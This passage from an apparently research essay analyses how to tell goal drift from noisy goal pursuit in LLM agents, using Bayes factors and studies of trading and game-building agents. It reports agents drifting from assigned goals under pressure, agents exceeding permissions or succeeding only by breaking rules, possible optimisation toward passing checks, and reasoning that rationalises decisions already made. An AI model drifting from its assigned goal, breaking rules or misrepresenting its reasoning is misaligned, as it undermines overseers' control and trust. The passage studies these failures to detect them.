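| Pursuit of profit, but the agent thinks the instruction covers only new money | Profitable stocks | Keeps them until an instruction clearly covers them |
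| Imitation of the earlier agent's choice of stocks | Low-emission stocks | Keeps them if the earlier agent did |
| Imitation of the earlier agent's habit of buying without selling | Profitable stocks | Keeps them |

The purchases are evidence against competent pursuit of low emissions, and the lack of sales is evidence against pursuit of profit with only random errors. Suppose both kinds of agent have a 95% chance each quarter of making the right purchase for their goal and, independently, a 95% chance of making the right decision about selling. Ten quarters of profitable purchases without a sale have the same probability under both explanations, 0.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 trillion. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1, even though the record is strong evidence against both explanations.

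Suppose there is a 10% chance that a profit-seeking agent never considers selling. The probability of the record then rises to at least 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6%, which is a trillion times higher than under either of the other explanations. The exact factor depends on the made-up error rates, but a single lasting omission explains ten missed sales much better than ten separate accidents do.

A mixed goal doesn't easily explain the pattern either. According to the prompt, the analysts' forecasts already account for trading fees, so the agent can sell one stock and buy another at no extra cost. An agent whose goal depends on the makeup of its portfolio should therefore treat money already invested and new money alike, whatever weights it gives to profit and emissions. A mixed goal would explain the difference only if it also included something like a dislike of selling.

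The pattern therefore favours a systematic error in pursuing the assigned goal over competent pursuit of a new one, but it doesn't show which error. The cause may be an unclear instruction. The profit prompt referred to "previous investments that can be sold if no longer optimal" but contained no direct instruction to sell, whereas the prompt for agents that had to minimise emissions in the second phase did. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B called two low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit orders to sell. So it hadn't simply forgotten to sell, and it seems to have thought it needed permission.

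Unclear wording can't be the whole explanation for the older models. Arike and colleagues explicitly told their agents to sell high-emission stocks in the second phase, yet the inaction scores were consistently higher than the action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed almost the same pattern as the newer models in goal switching without pressure, with an action score near zero and an inaction score that grew with the length of the first phase. An unclear sentence should have about the same effect after two quarters as after 64. When they erased the history at the end of the first phase but left the portfolio alone, longer first phases no longer led to significantly more drift. This suggests that the cause was something in the history, such as a habit of not selling, rather than the difficulty of managing a larger portfolio.

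### Imitation of earlier behaviour

Imitation is harder to distinguish from drift when an agent also copies earlier purchases. Qwen3-235B kept buying low-emission stocks after taking over from a drifted agent, as it would if it had adopted that agent's goal. But after its own history of profit-seeking, it also kept maximising profit when the prompt told it to minimise emissions. Imitation predicts both results, while a lasting preference for low emissions predicts only the first.

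The pressure is a confounder because it favoured the same goal as the history in both experiments. Pressure alone can't easily explain the first result, since Qwen3-235B withstood 30 quarters of similar pressure when it started with an empty history. Pressure and history together may still have had more effect than history alone.

An agent can imitate a method as well as particular purchases. In one inherited run, Qwen3-235B looked up the emissions of the six stocks on offer and decided to favour the lowest, so it wasn't just repeating the names of stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. It may have copied the routine of looking up emissions and buying the lowest, or it may have adopted low emissions as a goal. An analyst could test this by adding a quarter in which selling an oil stock the agent already holds would reduce emissions more than any purchase. The agent should sell the stock if it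 has adopted the goal, but not if it is only copying the buying routine.

Arjmandi divides drift into two failures, both closer to error than to a new goal. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. In "binding drift", the intention and the object it concerns are present, but the model no longer connects them. A trading agent might still have the instruction to sell unsuitable stocks in its context but fail to apply it to the ones in its portfolio. Repeating the goal in the prompt should help with commitment drift, while labelling each stock as suitable or unsuitable should help with binding drift.

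### Models from the second half of 2026

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) measured whether recent models stayed on task while building browser games from scratch. This analysis covered three models, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two GPT models date from September 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). A typical build took several hours and around a thousand calls to the model, and software compressed the history several times during the build.

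The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of every run. A language model judged whether each action still served the task and, separately, whether it followed the agent's initial plan. Over full runs, between 96% and 100% of the actions served the task. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's figure was 84.5% in the first quarter and 96.2% in the last, whereas drift would have lowered it over time. Most of its violations were of instructions about how to work, such as writing code when asked only to plan. Without them, its overall figure rises from 96.1% to 99.3%.

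These agents made many mistakes while staying on task. The best configuration passed less than two-thirds of the functional tests, weighted by requirement. If the judge assessed the actions correctly, an analyst who inferred drift from these failures would have been wrong about most of them.

A change of plan can also be mistaken for a change of goal. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan in 100% of sampled actions in the first quarter and 91.4% in the last, but all of its sampled actions still served the task. Most of the unplanned work fell within scope that was approved after the agent wrote the plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift as an open challenge and notes that current testing has no criterion for drift.

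The game-building study gives little evidence about resistance to pressure, because the tasks included no messages arguing for another goal. Its measure could also miss a new goal that resembles the assigned one. For example, Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and isolated tests, which never show the game on screen. An agent whose only goal was to pass such checks would behave similarly, and a judge could reasonably say that every check served the task.

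### What a full calculation would need

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated a Bayes factor comparing a drifted goal with noisy pursuit of the assigned one for a language-model agent. Okcu and colleagues probably came closest. They fitted a Boltzmann model to an agent's moves in a small grid, but they inferred a single set of values and didn't compare an assigned goal with a new one. *IR³* (2026) and the audit by Bou and colleagues both infer a reward function that explains how training changed a model's behaviour, but neither tests for a change within a single run.

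One obstacle is working out the value of each action. This is easiest in the stock market, where growth and emissions are known, but even there an analyst has to decide what counts as an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once put 60% of its budget into the stock with the highest forecast and 40% into the second highest. The 40% was a mistake if the agent cared only about expected profit, but sensible if it also wanted to limit risk. Arike and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping stocks into two clusters, which makes the scores easier to interpret but hides smaller errors.

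In open-ended tasks such as coding, an analyst who takes the values for the Boltzmann rule from the model's internal activations risks using values that do not determine the agent's actions. *Represented but Not Used* (Aghzal, 2026) found that agents can represent the value of actions without reliably using it to choose. Changing the activations in the direction that encodes value had only limited effects on the agents' choices.

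An analyst can't always assume that the agent was able to take a good action. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that exceed their permissions, checks this with repeated runs of eight models on hundreds of tasks. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a violation. No model completed 54 of the remaining 89 tasks, and the models completed the other 35 only by breaking the rules. A violation is better evidence of drift when the task has a known safe solution than when no model has found one, although one model's success doesn't show that another has the same ability.

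A second obstacle is that the steps are not independent. Thirty wrong purchases may all come from a single decision, like the commuter's four days on route A, and then they are no stronger evidence than one wrong purchase. The original simulation makes the steps more dependent by praising an agent after it deviates, so one accidental purchase can lead to more pressure in the same direction.

Separate runs can depend on each other too. In the goal-switching experiments by Arike and colleagues, all 20 runs for a given model and first-phase length continued from the same recorded history. In the main takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues, every new model continued the same drifted run. These runs show how models respond to one history but tell us much less about how they would respond to others, so an analyst who treated them as independent samples of all possible histories would be overconfident.

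The third obstacle is that a language model has a setting that looks like β but isn't. A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The sampling temperature T determines how strongly it favours tokens with high scores:

P(token) ∝ exp(logit / T)

The rationality parameter β multiplies the values of actions under a goal, while 1/T, the inverse of the sampling temperature, multiplies the logits of tokens. β and 1/T would be proportional only if the agent chose its action with one token and the logits were proportional to the actions' values. Okcu and colleagues sampled their model at a temperature of 0.7 and separately set β to 1 when they fitted its values.

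Suppose an agent buys the right stock 90% of the time at T = 1. If a single token decided the purchase, halving the temperature would square the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, and the agent would be right 98.8% of the time. But if the agent first writes several paragraphs and misreads the forecasts in 10% of runs, it might misread them just as often at the lower temperature. Even near zero temperature, an agent can make the same mistake every time. Rerunning the agent at several temperatures can show how much of its error comes from sampling, but the analyst still has to estimate β from the agent's choices.

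### Evidence from stated reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same action. In one run by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was supposed to maximise profit and correctly noted which stock had the highest expected growth. It then bought a different one, citing criticism of the first company and a need to focus on sustainability. This makes a misread forecast unlikely, though the agent may still have misunderstood whether the criticism changed its instructions.

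Written reasoning can also help distinguish a mistaken belief from an abandoned goal. In *StoreBench* (2026), agents run a simulated online store for a year. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash asserted that a background process was already running the store, and then only waited. Its average score was about 0.1 in those attempts and 0.80 in the five where it operated the store. Given its stated belief, waiting was a sensible way to pursue the assigned goal, although its inactivity alone might suggest that it had abandoned that goal.

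*ConflictBench* (2026) makes an informal version of the comparison using agents' stated reasoning. When an agent fails a task, a language-model judge reads the agent's reasoning and decides whether the agent lacked ability or had the wrong values. The judge is also instructed to treat a late turn towards self-preservation as a failure of values, so it could misdiagnose an agent that made such a turn because it misunderstood the situation.

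The reasons an agent gives may not be what determined its choice. Okcu and colleagues measured when an agent's preferred move stopped changing and when the agent committed to a move in writing. In 753 decisions where they could identify both points, the preference settled first 99.87% of the time, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Some of the reasoning in between may have justified a choice the agent had already made.

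Agents can also infer their goals from their own records. At the end of each goal-switching run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was "generally following". The answers correlated strongly with the drift scores, but an agent could give such an answer by reading its earlier trades, as an outside observer would. In the experiment where Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked back at its profitable purchases and wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate, although it had followed its original instructions correctly.

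Asking the question can correct the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In one run by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o answered by restating its low-emissions goal and recommending the sale of two high-emission stocks it still held. This fits an error of omission better than a new goal, because a reminder was enough to return the model to its assigned goal.

To include an agent's statement of its goal in the Bayes factor, the analyst needs the statement's probability under each explanation. Suppose a drifted agent would state the competing goal 60% of the time and an agent making mistakes would do so 5% of the time. The statement then favours drift by a factor of 12. If an agent making mistakes would infer the competing goal from its own trades and state it 40% of the time, the factor falls to 1.5. The analyst also can't multiply this factor by the one from the trades, because a statement inferred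 from those trades adds no new evidence.
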